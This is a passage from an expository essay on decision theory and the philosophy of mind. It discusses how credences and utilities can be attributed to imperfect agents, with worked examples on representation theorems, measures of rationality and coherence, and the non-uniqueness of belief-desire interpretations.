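Lewis's theory can also apply to odd individuals, as his comparison with a defective calculator showed. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott explains this with Typikarl, an imaginary man whose beliefs, desires and choices are, unlike any real person's, typical in every respect. To find out what Karl, the person being interpreted, believes, an interpreter first works out which physical states typically play the roles of which beliefs, then checks which of those states Karl is in.

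Lewis's best-known example, from 1980, is a madman whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes the pain, which makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis thought the madman is still in pain, because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in most people. Similarly, Ana could have a credence of 0.3 in rain that never affects whether she takes her umbrella, provided the same state guides such choices in most people.

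If nobody satisfies every clause, it matters whether people violate different clauses or the same one. Suppose each of ten people violates a different one of the ten clauses. Each clause is still true of nine people, so the states typically play the whole role. If all ten people instead violate the choice rule, the states don't play that part of the role in anyone. The Allais pattern resembles this second case.

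Elliott allows for this, since he requires only an approximate fit even for typical people. The appeal to typical people explains why Karl can differ from them, but Elliott still needs some idea of how closely a typical person must fit the theory.

The approach also requires the same physical state to occur in many people. This is plausible for pain. But Elliott explains that Lewis often preferred to treat a person's entire system of beliefs and desires as a single state, and probably no two people have ever had exactly the same system. It helps that Lewis counted possible people as well as actual ones, if their anatomy and the laws of nature are similar enough. But then whether Ana has a credence of 0.3 depends partly on how that state would affect people who never existed. Functionalists can accept this because they already rely on facts about what would have happened, but it means that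 a survey of real people can't by itself establish what is typical.

### If people are not near enough

If people turned out to be too far from the theory, Lewis's definition would imply that they have no credences. One response would be to accept this, since it is easier to deny that people have the credences of decision theory than to deny that they are ever confident of anything. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, distinguishes the everyday notion of a degree of belief from a technical notion that theorists stipulate to explain choices. A psychologist could conclude that Ana has no degrees of belief in the technical sense and still think that she is more confident of rain than of snow. Lewis could separate the two notions less easily, because he thought that decision theory without its frills was the core of everyday psychology.

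Another response is to accept that people's credences are indeterminate. In 1972 Lewis held that terms name nothing if two realisations are equally near. By 1974, as Elliott explains, he held that if two interpretations are equally good, the truth is indeterminate between them. Suppose that A and B are equally near, and that A gives Ana a credence of 0.3 in rain while B gives her 0.15. On both interpretations she thinks rain is less likely than not, so she definitely thinks that, but there is no fact about whether her credence is above 0.2. This is more plausible than the conclusion that she has no opinion about the weather. But indeterminacy doesn't help if every interpretation is far from the theory.

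### Theories for less rational people

One can also revise the theory until people do realise it. Elliott (2017) does this, proving a representation theorem for people who are often irrational. Their credences needn't obey the laws of probability, so they may doubt a logical truth, or give a statement more credence than something it implies. One of them might have a credence of 0.2 that the first horse will win a race, 0.1 that the second will, and 0.4 that one or the other will.

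The theorem covers only simple gambles, with one outcome if a statement *P* is true and another if it is false. Elliott writes such a gamble as [*o*₁, *P*; *o*₂] and assumes that people value it as follows, where Cr stands for credence and *U* for utility:

*U*([*o*₁, *P*; *o*₂]) = Cr(*P*) × *U*(*o*₁ and *P*) + Cr(not-*P*) × *U*(*o*₂ and not-*P*)

Suppose a gamble gives Ana an outcome worth 10 to her if it rains and one worth 0 if it doesn't, and she likes the gamble exactly as much as a sure outcome worth 3. If her credences in rain and no rain add up to 1, her credence in rain is 0.3. The description of each outcome has to include the weather, as in "winning a prize on a rainy day", because the prize might otherwise be worth more to her in one kind of weather than the other.

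Because the theorem covers so few gambles, it can apply to a person who chooses badly among other gambles. In the Allais problem, gamble B has three possible outcomes (nothing, $1 million and $5 million), so it falls outside the theorem. The theorem can therefore still apply to someone who makes the Allais choices.

To conclude that Ana actually has the credences the theorem assigns her, we need further assumptions, which Elliott lists. She must in fact value these gambles by his formula, and her credences and utilities must have the form the theorem assumes. If she satisfies the axioms only under special conditions, such as being sober and unhurried, those conditions must not change her credences. He thinks that no existing theorem meets all the requirements for ordinary people, and that theorists should remove the unrealistic assumptions step by step.

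His theorem still assumes that people are neutral about risk, which the experiments call into question. The gambler in the earlier example gives a 10 per cent chance of a prize a weight of 0.19. If we applied Elliott's formula to that gamble, we would mistake this weight for her credence, although she knows that the chance is one in ten. Elliott says that in such cases we should ask what she would prefer if she were neutral about risk. But to answer that, we would already need to know which part of her behaviour comes from her credences and which from her attitude to risk.

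The theorem also requires the theorist to specify in advance which statements a person has credences about. It derives credences from preferences alone, whereas Elliott agrees that responding to evidence is part of what credences do. He therefore doesn't think the theorem gives a complete definition.

Other theorists have weakened different assumptions. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) also presents a theorem for measuring the credences of partly irrational agents. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, considers agents who don't know everything that follows from what they know. He uses such an agent's preferences to derive the possibilities it recognises, and shows that an expected utility representation exists under very weak conditions. Weaker conditions make the theory more widely applicable, but we learn less about a person from knowing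 that she meets them.

Elliott cites the philosopher Richard Bradley as one of those who have relaxed the theory's idealisations without losing its general character. Bradley's 2017 theory covers agents who may lack an exact credence in a statement or a preference between some options. A range of credences can represent such an agent. Suppose that Ana's credence in rain ranges from 0.2 to 0.3. Leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility at 0.2 (8.0 against 7.6), and carrying it has the higher expected utility at 0.3 (7.4 against 7.0). On a cautious rule, she prefers an act only if it has the higher expected utility throughout the range, so here she has no preference.

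A range is more realistic than an exact number, and it keeps most of what the theory implies about belief. But Elliott thinks models that use sets of probability functions are only marginally more realistic than the standard theory. In these models, people still can't give a statement more credence than something it implies, even if they haven't noticed the implication.

### Making the best use of limited resources

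Lewis's remark about cutting corners anticipates a more radical revision. In resource-rational analysis, psychologists ask how a mind would work if it made the best use of limited time, memory and computing power. They evaluate procedures for choosing, and count the cost of each procedure against it:

value of a procedure = average utility of the acts it leads to − cost of using it

Suppose that the chance of rain varies evenly from 0 to 1 over the year, and that working out expected utilities costs Ana 0.5 in time and trouble each morning. Glancing at her phone costs 0.05, and the cloud appears exactly when the chance of rain exceeds 0.25. Her options are:

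| Procedure | Average utility of acts | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate every morning | 7.25 | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| Follow the cloud picture | 7.25 | 0.05 | 7.20 |
| Always carry the umbrella | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 |

Ana does best by following the picture. If she loses her phone, she should carry the umbrella every day, because calculating would gain her only 0.25 on average through better acts and would lose her 0.5. This explains well why a sensible person might have such habits. But neither habit requires her to consult a credence in rain, even though the psychologist uses probabilities to work out the best procedure.

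A defender of credences could reply that some decisions are worth the effort of thinking. If Ana is choosing between a garden and a hall for her wedding, she might lose far more than 0.5 by choosing wrongly, so she may think hard about how likely rain is. The revised theory would define a credence as a state that guides choice when thinking is worth the effort. Psychologists could test whether people have such states by raising the stakes and checking whether choices become more sensitive to the evidence.

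### When a revision changes the subject

Elliott warns theorists not to depart too far from ordinary concepts "lest we change the topic". The detective story suggests a test for whether a revision does this. Correcting the time from 11:17 to 11:37 doesn't change who Y is, because Peacock is Y in both the realisation of the corrected story and the nearest realisation of the original. In the same way, a revised theory of choice is still about credences and utilities if the states that realise it are also the nearest realisation of the original theory, and are near enough.

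Prospect theory has a good chance of passing this test. If it is true, people still have states that track how likely outcomes are and states that track how good they are, and the two still combine to produce choices. Replacing exact credences with ranges is a smaller change. But a habit of always carrying an umbrella is not a belief about rain, even if it is the best habit to have, because with only the habit, Ana would carry the umbrella even if she came to enjoy getting wet.

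The test is less decisive between these cases, because it relies on the same unmeasured idea of nearness. Comparing each revision with the version before it is not enough either. If theorists replace one of ten clauses at a time, each new version shares nine clauses with the last, but after ten replacements all the original clauses may be gone.

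## Measuring how closely an agent fits

Lewis never gave a measure of nearness, but economists and philosophers have measures of narrower kinds of fit. Some score how consistent a person's choices or credences are, and others score how well a theory predicts or summarises what people do. A theorist could try using one of these scores, instead of counting clauses, to decide whether Ana is near enough to decision theory.

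### The cost of inconsistent choices

Economists can test whether choices are consistent without knowing what a person wants. Suppose a shopper buys two goods on two occasions:

| Prices of the two goods | What she buys | What it costs | What the other bundle would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 and £2 | 2 of the first, 4 of the second | £10 | £8 |
| £2 and £1 | 4 of the first, 2 of the second | £10 | £8 |

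Each time, she could have bought the other bundle and had £2 left to spend. Her first choice suggests she prefers the first bundle, and her second suggests the opposite. No utility function fits both choices if she always likes having more.

In 1972 the economist Sydney Afriat proposed a way to measure how serious such a contradiction is, the critical cost efficiency index. The idea is to disregard small savings. For a fraction *f* between 0 and 1, her choice of bundle *x* counts as evidence that she likes it at least as much as bundle *y* only if

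*f* × (cost of *x*) ≥ cost of *y*

If the left side is strictly larger, the choice counts as evidence that she prefers *x*. The index is the largest *f* at which her choices don't contradict each other, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. At 0.9, the left side is £9 and the right side is £8, so her choices still contradict each other. At 0.8, the two sides are equal, and her choices show only that she likes each bundle at least as much as the other, which is possible if she is indifferent. Her index is therefore 0.8. She spent £10 when £8 would have bought something she apparently likes just as much, so she wasted a fifth of her money.

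In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) calculated the index for 1,182 Dutch adults. Each participant made 25 choices, dividing points between two accounts. The exchange rate between the accounts varied, so participants could usually get more points in one account than in the other. A computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and the participant received only the points in it.

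The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. Older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. The least and most educated differed by 2.6 points, and women and men by 2.4.

Higher scores also predicted greater wealth. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth for each standard deviation increase in the score of the person who managed their finances, after adjusting for income, education and occupation. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the index reflects a general ability to make decisions. The association barely changed when they added further controls, which supports their interpretation. But the main analysis covered about 500 households and shows only a correlation. Managing more money might also teach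 people to choose consistently.

Someone can score highly without choosing sensibly. A person who always puts every point in the first account scores a perfect 1, even though she gets fewer points for the same chance of winning whenever that account is more expensive. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Because the accounts were equally likely to pay out, someone who cares only about her winnings should be willing to make the mirrored choice too.

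Suppose the shopper's two goods are points in the two accounts. Her first purchase then puts more points in the expensive account. That choice contradicts nothing by itself, so it scores 1. Its mirror image is the same as her second purchase, and adding it lowers the score to 0.8. When Choi and colleagues included the mirror images, the average score in their experiment fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

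### Distance from expected utility

Afriat's index tests whether a person's choices maximise some utility function, which need not be an expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measure how far the choices are from maximising expected utility. They hold the person's utility function fixed, let her credences vary from choice to choice, and calculate how far those credences would have to differ from the true chances for all her choices to maximise expected utility.

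Suppose she divides points between two accounts with prices *p*₁ and *p*₂. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be her credences that each account will pay out, and let *u*′(*x*) be the extra utility of one more point when she already has *x*. If she maximises expected utility and puts something in both accounts, then

*q*₁*u*′(*x*₁) / *q*₂*u*′(*x*₂) = *p*₁/*p*₂

Otherwise she could do better by moving a little money from one account to the other. Echenique and colleagues also assume that she isn't risk-seeking, so an extra point is never worth more to her when she already has more points.

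For the choice of 2 points in the first account and 4 in the second, at prices of 1 and 2, the right side of the equation is 1/2. Since *u*′(2) is at least as large as *u*′(4), *q*₁/*q*₂ can be at most 1/2. So she must be treating the second account as at least twice as likely to pay out as the first, although the two are equally likely. Echenique and colleagues write the required distortion as a factor of 1 + *e*, so here *e* is 1. A person's score is the smallest *e* that can account for all her choices, and someone who fits the theory exactly scores 0.

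They also prove that the score would be the same if the person's utilities had fluctuated instead of her credences, or if she had misperceived the prices. This makes the score easy to apply, but a theorist can't use it to tell which part of the theory went wrong, such as whether Ana's credences or her utilities were at fault.

Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to the Dutch data and two similar American experiments, with over 3,700 participants in total. Only five people fitted expected utility theory exactly. The median scores in the three experiments were 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A score of 2.5 means that at least one choice makes sense only if the person treated an even chance as odds of 3.5 to 1, or about 78 per cent. One bad choice can therefore determine the whole score, but the general pattern held when the researchers dropped each person's one or two worst choices.

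Many people who were perfectly consistent by Afriat's index were far from expected utility. Their scores on the new measure varied as much as everyone else's. The two measures were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.35 in absolute value. Younger people, employed people and people who did well on cognitive tests tended to be closer to expected utility. In the Dutch data, people with higher incomes were not significantly closer, although they had done better on Afriat's index.

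Even two measures of distance from expected utility can disagree. The economist Matthew Polisson and colleagues adapted Afriat's method of shrinking budgets to test expected utility theory. One American participant scored a perfect 1 on their index by dividing her points almost evenly every time. She was far from the theory on Echenique and colleagues' measure, because her small departures from an even split often favoured the more expensive account. Whether she is nearly an expected utility maximiser depends on whether we measure how much she lost or how badly she responded to prices.

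### Incoherent credences

Some philosophers measure the coherence of credences directly. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't. Her credences add up to 0.8, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1.

One way to measure her incoherence is to find the nearest coherent credences. Here these are 0.4 and 0.6, each of which differs from hers by 0.1. The straight-line distance between the two pairs is

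√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

Another measure is how much a bookmaker could win from her. If she thinks 30p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p is fair for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, she should be willing to sell both. She would then collect 80p and pay out £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Tickets with larger prizes would produce a larger loss, so the measure has to divide the loss by the size of the bets. Here, dividing the 20p loss by the two tickets' combined prizes of £2 gives 0.1.

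*Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) compares these two kinds of measure with a third, based on which subsets of a person's credences are coherent. Staffel favours one Dutch book measure and a distance measure that corresponds to it.

The choice of measure can change who counts as more coherent. Suppose Ana and Ben each have credences about the same five unrelated questions. Ana's are coherent except for the pair about rain. Ben's credences in "yes" and "no" add up to 0.94 on every question. If we add up the changes each would need to make to become coherent, Ana needs 0.2 and Ben needs 0.3, so Ana is nearer to coherence. But Ben is nearer by straight-line distance, which is 0.14 for Ana and 0.09 for Ben. Straight-line distance squares the changes before adding them, which gives large changes more weight relative to small ones.

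Coherence also constrains credences in combinations of statements. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives the example of warm and rainy weather, where the credences must satisfy

P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) = P(warm or rainy)

If Ana gives these the values 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, each pair of opposites might still add up to 1, but the left side comes to 0.8 and the right side is 0.9. A test that covered only warmth and rain separately would miss the problem.

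These measures leave out most of what a credence is supposed to do. Someone who is 99 per cent confident of snow in July and 1 per cent confident of no snow has coherent credences. So does someone whose coherent credences never affect what she does. Incoherent credences can even guide choices better than coherent ones. If the true chance of rain is 0.3, carrying the umbrella is the better choice. Ana's incoherent credences of 0.3 and 0.5 favour carrying it (by 5.8 to 5.0, with the original utilities), while coherent credences of 0.2 and 0.8 would lead her to leave it. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues more generally that the size of a Dutch book is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. It recommends scoring rules instead, which are formulas that grade credences against what happens.

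### How much a theory predicts

A theory can predict people badly because it is wrong or because people are unpredictable. To separate the two, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a theory's error with the error of a naive guess and with the lowest error that anyone could achieve from the same information:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

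If the error is 100 for the naive guess, 40 for the theory and 20 for the best possible prediction, the theory removes 60 of the 80 removable units of error, so its completeness is 75 per cent.

They applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who had valued 50 gambles by naming the sure amount they considered as good as each one. The naive guess was the gamble's average payoff. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers predicted the average answer that other responses gave for each gamble. The errors are average squared differences between predictions and answers:

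| Prediction | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Naive guess | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer for each gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

The 11 per cent figure understates how well expected utility theory fits, because the naive guess that people value a gamble at its average payoff is already a version of the theory, with utility equal to money. The figure measures only what a curved utility function adds. The choice of gambles also matters. On Peterson and colleagues' much larger collection, expected utility theory is about 90 per cent complete and prospect theory about 93 per cent, if we take a coin toss as the naive guess and their unconstrained network as the best achievable.

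Fudenberg and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they tested a theory of how people play unfamiliar games. The theory was 68 per cent complete on one set of games and 97 per cent complete on another set, where one action had a much higher average payoff than the rest.

Prospect theory's 95 per cent also describes the group of students better than it describes any one of them. The researchers made one prediction per gamble, so differences between students count as unpredictable, and these differences account for much of the remaining error of 65.58. A theory that predicted the average answers would be 100 per cent complete in this sense, even if no student followed it.

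### Whether the theory could have failed

A theory might also predict well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain prospect theory's high completeness. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a second measure, restrictiveness. To measure it, the researcher randomly generates many sets of artificial answers, within broad limits, and fits the theory to each one. Restrictiveness is the theory's average error on these sets divided by the naive guess's average error.

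Suppose the naive guess misses the artificial answers by 100 on average. A theory that can be adjusted to miss them by 10 has a restrictiveness of 0.1, and one that still misses them by 90 has a restrictiveness of 0.9. If both theories are 75 per cent complete on real people, the second theory's fit is more impressive, because it would have fit poorly if people had behaved differently.

How restrictive prospect theory is depends on what we count as part of it. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, points out that economists consider some versions more plausible than others. They expect people to distort probabilities substantially and to value money almost in proportion to its amount. Using the Zurich data, she found that the theory's equations alone exclude little conceivable behaviour, but that adding the parameter values estimated in earlier studies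 excludes most of the rest.

Einsiedler then used parameter values from those earlier estimates to predict the students' answers to gambles over gains, without fitting anything to the students. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it has when fitted. Expected utility theory kept 85 per cent, though its fitted completeness was lower. A rival theory, on which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, kept only 3 per cent. About two thirds of prospect theory's success on these gambles therefore reflects what economists already believed about people, and the rest depends on fitting it to the students' answers.

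A more flexible theory often fits better, so it can score higher on completeness but lower on restrictiveness. Neither measure determines how much added flexibility a given improvement in fit justifies. The economist Reinhard Selten had earlier proposed the score *r* − *a*, where *r* is the share of the time a theory is right and *a* is the share of possible outcomes it allows. A theory that allows 4 outcomes out of 16 and is right half the time scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

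Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, replaces the subtraction with a measure of how much a theory shortens the description of the data. Both a theory's flexibility and its mistakes add to the length. By Cueva's formula, the theory that scored 0.25 makes the description about 6 per cent longer than it would be without any theory. When he reanalysed an experiment on cooperation, the best theory of this kind likewise scored positive on Selten's measure and negative on his own.

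Counting a theory's adjustable numbers is a poor way to measure its flexibility. Cueva simulated choices from expected utility theory and from a rival that distorts probabilities instead of utilities, each with two adjustable numbers. When expected utility theory had generated the data, two standard methods that count adjustable numbers correctly identified it as the source 48 per cent of the time, because the rival was flexible enough to fit the noise. Cueva's method did so 99 per cent of the time.

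### Patterns and their exceptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used compression in *Real Patterns* (1991) to explain the sense in which beliefs are real. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are not physical parts of an object but help us predict what it will do. An observer who ascribes beliefs to a person can predict her behaviour without tracking every cell in her brain. Dennett argues that this works because the behaviour contains a pattern. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, even if nobody has found that description.

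A pattern can be real to a greater or lesser degree. Geometry Matters reproduces an example by Tyler Millhouse, six versions of a checkerboard with increasing amounts of random noise. Each takes up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. The clean checkerboard compresses to 1 kilobyte, the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58, and the noisiest doesn't compress at all.

The same test can be applied to Ana. Suppose a psychologist records whether she takes her umbrella on 1,000 mornings. A plain list needs 1,000 bits, one for each morning. Alternatively, the psychologist can state a rule and then list the exceptions. If the reader already has the forecasts and knows what was in Ana's hallway each morning, three rules might compare as follows. The lengths of the rules are invented, and the cost of the exceptions follows from how many there are:

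| Rule | Mornings it gets wrong | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She always takes it | 25% | 10 | 816 | 826 |
| She takes it if the chance of rain is above 0.25 | 10% | 30 | 474 | 504 |
| The same, with adjustments for her bag, her neighbour and her mood | 5% | 250 | 292 | 542 |

All three descriptions are shorter than the list, so all three patterns are real by Dennett's test. The descriptions are compatible because each one, together with its own list of exceptions, reproduces the record perfectly. Part of what counts as noise under the second rule counts as an effect of the bag under the third.

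The second rule gives the shortest description, although it makes twice as many mistakes as the third. Over 10,000 mornings with the same error rates, however, the second rule needs about 4,727 bits and the third only about 3,121, because the longer rule is stated once while its savings on exceptions grow with the record. The best description of Ana therefore depends partly on the length of the record.

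Dennett's test does supply a natural cut-off, the length of the plain list, but it is very easy to meet. A 30-bit rule that is wrong on 38 per cent of 1,000 mornings still saves a few bits, and over 10,000 mornings a rule can be wrong 46 per cent of the time and still pass. With enough data, any rule that does better than a coin toss describes a real pattern. The first rule in the table passes easily without mentioning rain, belief or desire, so passing can't be enough to show that Ana has credences.

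### Rankings and cut-offs

Lewis's rule requires a ranking to find the nearest realisation and a cut-off to decide whether it is near enough. Apart from Dennett's, the cut-offs that researchers use with these measures come from outside the measures. Economists sometimes treat 0.95 as a passing score on Afriat's index. In an earlier experiment, 60 of 93 students and staff at Berkeley passed. But 0.95 is a convention, and someone who wastes 6 per cent of her budget doesn't differ in kind from someone who wastes 4 per cent.

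Echenique and colleagues have a better reason for their cut-off. They imagine a person who maximises expected utility but sometimes misperceives prices, and they calculate how large a score such mistakes could plausibly produce. Under the assumptions that made the test hardest to pass, 30 per cent of participants failed in the Dutch experiment, and 11 and 21 per cent in the two American ones. Under other assumptions, far fewer failed. The cut-off identifies people whose choices probably couldn't come from a perfect maximiser who misperceives prices, but it doesn't determine how imperfect a maximiser can be and still have credences and utilities.

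The scores also depend on the test. A person who faces 50 budgets has more chances to contradict herself than one who faces 25, and Echenique and colleagues' score can't exceed a limit set by the range of prices offered. If having a credence required a certain score, Ana might lose her credence in rain because a psychologist asked her more questions. Theorists could avoid this by agreeing on a standard set of questions, but they would need a reason to prefer that set to an easier or harder one.

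The measures do support some comparisons. If one interpretation of Ana predicts her choices better than another, gives her more coherent credences and is no more flexible, we can reasonably call it nearer. When the measures disagree, we have to decide how much each one matters, which raises the problem of weighting clauses again.

The problem of how to weight the clauses returns even for a theorist who uses only one measure. Completeness and compression would both favour the earlier interpretation B, which made sense of Ana's umbrella choices, over interpretation A, which satisfied every clause but the choice rule, if they were applied to a record of those choices, because the record contains nothing about what surprises her. A theorist who adopts either measure therefore gives the choice rule all the weight.

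## Different credences and utilities that fit the same choices

Suppose a theorist does give the choice rule all the weight, and that Ana never breaks it. Her choices still leave her credences and utilities open. In the original table, she gives rain a credence of 0.3. Double that to 0.6, halve both utilities in rain, and multiply both utilities in dry weather by 1.75:

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | Dry (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
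|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 3 | 14 | 7.4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 17.5 | 7.0 |

Both acts keep their original scores because expected utility depends only on credence multiplied by utility. Doubling the credence in rain cancels out halving the utilities for rain, and lowering the credence in dry weather from 0.7 to 0.4 cancels out multiplying the utilities for dry weather by 1.75. Any other act would keep its score too, even though the original Ana expects a dry day and the rescaled Ana expects rain.

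An interpreter can't tell which description is right by changing the forecast. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of rain by the ratio of the evidence's probability on a wet day to its probability on a dry one. The original Ana starts with rain odds of 3 to 7 and leaves the umbrella if they fall below 1 to 3. The rescaled Ana starts with odds of 3 to 2 and leaves it if they fall below 7 to 6. Both thresholds are seven ninths of the starting odds, so the same forecasts change both decisions.

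An interpreter in the position Lewis imagined can't find out whether Ana expects rain just by asking her. The interpreter doesn't yet know what her words mean, and has to work that out together with what she believes.

### The assumption that rules out the rescaling

Savage's theorem derives a single probability function from a person's preferences, but it excludes the second table only by assuming that an outcome is worth the same to her in every state of the world. Suppose an experimenter offers Ana a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry, and she picks the bet on dry weather. If the prize is worth 10 to her in any weather, the bets are worth 3 and 7, so she must think dry weather more likely. On the rescaled interpretation, the prize is worth 5 to her if it rains and 17.5 if it stays dry, and the bets are still worth 3 and 7 although she thinks rain more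 likely.

The assumption may be reasonable for small sums of money, but it is wrong for ice cream, which most people enjoy more in the sun. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard theorems misdescribe anyone whose utilities depend on the state of the world, which arguably includes ordinary people. A theorist could treat ice cream in the rain and ice cream in the sun as different outcomes. But then Ana can't compare the same prize in both kinds of weather, because she can't win ice cream in the rain on a dry day.

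In 1983 Lewis gave a more general argument that even a lifetime of evidence and choices leaves beliefs and desires open. Elliott illustrates it with numbers for three possible worlds. Suppose these worlds are alike in everything Karl will ever observe or do, and differ only in, say, what happens in a distant galaxy:

| | Credence | Utility | Twisted credence | Twisted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
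| World 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| World 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| World 3 | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

Both interpretations give the three worlds a total credence of 0.6 and a credence-weighted average utility of 7. Karl never sees anything that distinguishes these worlds, so new evidence changes their credences by the same factor, and both interpretations predict the same behaviour for the rest of his life. In the original interpretation, he thinks World 3 is the most likely of the three and likes it best, whereas in the twisted one he is certain that it isn't the real world and likes it least.

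### Strengths of belief that aren't probabilities

Savage's theorem also excludes less than it seems to, because it shows only that a single *probability* function fits the preferences. The philosopher Lyle Zynda discussed other representations in 2000, in which a person's strengths of belief break the laws of probability and she combines them with utilities by a different rule. Meacham and Weisberg give an example. If *p* is the probability that the theorem yields, let the strength of belief be

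*f*(*p*) = 1/(1 − *p*) − 2

and let it be infinite when *p* is 1. Ana's strength of belief in rain is then −0.57 instead of 0.3, and in dry weather it is 1.33 instead of 0.7. If she chooses by first converting these numbers back into probabilities and then averaging, she makes exactly the same choices.

Zynda concluded that only the features that all such representations share are real. Since *f* never changes the order of two strengths of belief, Ana is more confident of dry weather than of rain in all of them, so that is a fact about her. How much more confident she is depends on the choice of numbers, just as the number of degrees between two temperatures depends on the choice of scale.

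Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. Without stopping to think, most people would stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. They would take longer to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The size of the gap in confidence seems to explain the difference in speed. On Zynda's view, it would also make no sense to say that Ana is more confident of rain than Ben is.

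A defender of Zynda could recover much of this from comparisons of likelihood alone. Suppose Ana thinks rain is exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which three of the ten balls are red. Every representation has to preserve that comparison, and an interpreter can compare Ben's confidence with the same urn. This defence works only for people who can make such fine comparisons. The theorems assume that people can, but real people may not be able to.

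### From a representation to a state of mind

Even a unique representation might not describe a person's actual credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The representation theorem yields the credences and utilities he had before the blow, because it uses only his preferences.

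A functionalist will say that this couldn't happen, because a state that leads Holmes to protect Adler isn't a desire to harm her. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this adds an assumption to the theorem, and they examine several forms it could take:

| Assumption | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People satisfy the axioms, and the theorem describes their credences and utilities | People often break the axioms |
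| People nearly satisfy the axioms, and the theorem nearly describes them | Other theories come nearer, and the description is no longer precise |
| The theorem would describe people if they satisfied the axioms | Nobody has evidence about such people |
| "Credence" and "utility" just mean whatever the theorem yields | Most people then have neither, and anyone who has them maximises expected utility by definition |

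Their everyday example of a failure to maximise is people who drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

Lewis and Elliott need something like the assumption that people nearly satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg hold this assumption to a high standard, requiring that no equally abstract theory describe people better. A definition can tolerate errors that a psychologist would want to correct, so the loss of precision is a bigger problem than any failure to meet that standard. Meacham and Weisberg note that the claims that still hold when people only nearly satisfy the axioms, such as that people stake more on what they think is more likely, were already common sense. An interpreter can't use such claims to determine whether Ana's credence is 0.3 or 0.6.

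Elliott has a different objection, about the choices that the theorems start from. A theorem requires Ana's preferences between a great many pairs of acts, but her actual choice shows only which available act she likes best. Economists fill the gap by asking what she would choose if only two acts were available. Suppose she has a hundred options for the evening, with Thai food at the top and dancing like a chicken and singing a Springsteen ballad near the bottom. To learn which of the last two she prefers, an economist has to imagine an evening on which those are her only options. Ana would have to know this, or it couldn't affect what she does. But this would be such a strange thing to learn about the world, and would change her beliefs so much, that her choice would reveal little about her current preferences.

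Lewis relied instead on how a person would act if she had different evidence. Elliott argues that this doesn't solve the problem either. Ana might see that the Thai restaurant is closed, but no series of sights and sounds gives her only the information that she will do one of two particular things. He accepts that removing an option or two may leave her beliefs mostly unchanged, so an interpreter could learn how she ranks the local restaurants by watching what she does when her favourite is closed. But the theorems need a far larger ranking, so Elliott doubts that they can show how choices determine beliefs and desires.

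### Two places to find a preference

A theorist might know every calculation that leads to a person's choice and still not know which part of those calculations is a preference. Aronowitz argues for this in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* with the example of a diner who can have Xi'an noodles or eggplant and leans slightly towards the eggplant. Then she sees that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and she begins to favour the Xi'an noodles. The Lanzhou noodles are a decoy, an option that resembles another but is worse. Psychologists have often found that a decoy draws people towards the better of the two similar options.

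The diner seems to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that someone who prefers A to B when they are the only options can't prefer B to A when a third option is added.

Aronowitz describes two models of the diner that share the same mathematics. She adapts one of them, the structural model, from 2016 work by the psychologist Andrew Howes and his colleagues. In this model, the diner has a fixed utility for each dish but no direct access to it. The diner's decision process receives only noisy samples of the utilities and noisy reports of which dish ranks higher. A report that Xi'an noodles beat another dish is some evidence that they are good.

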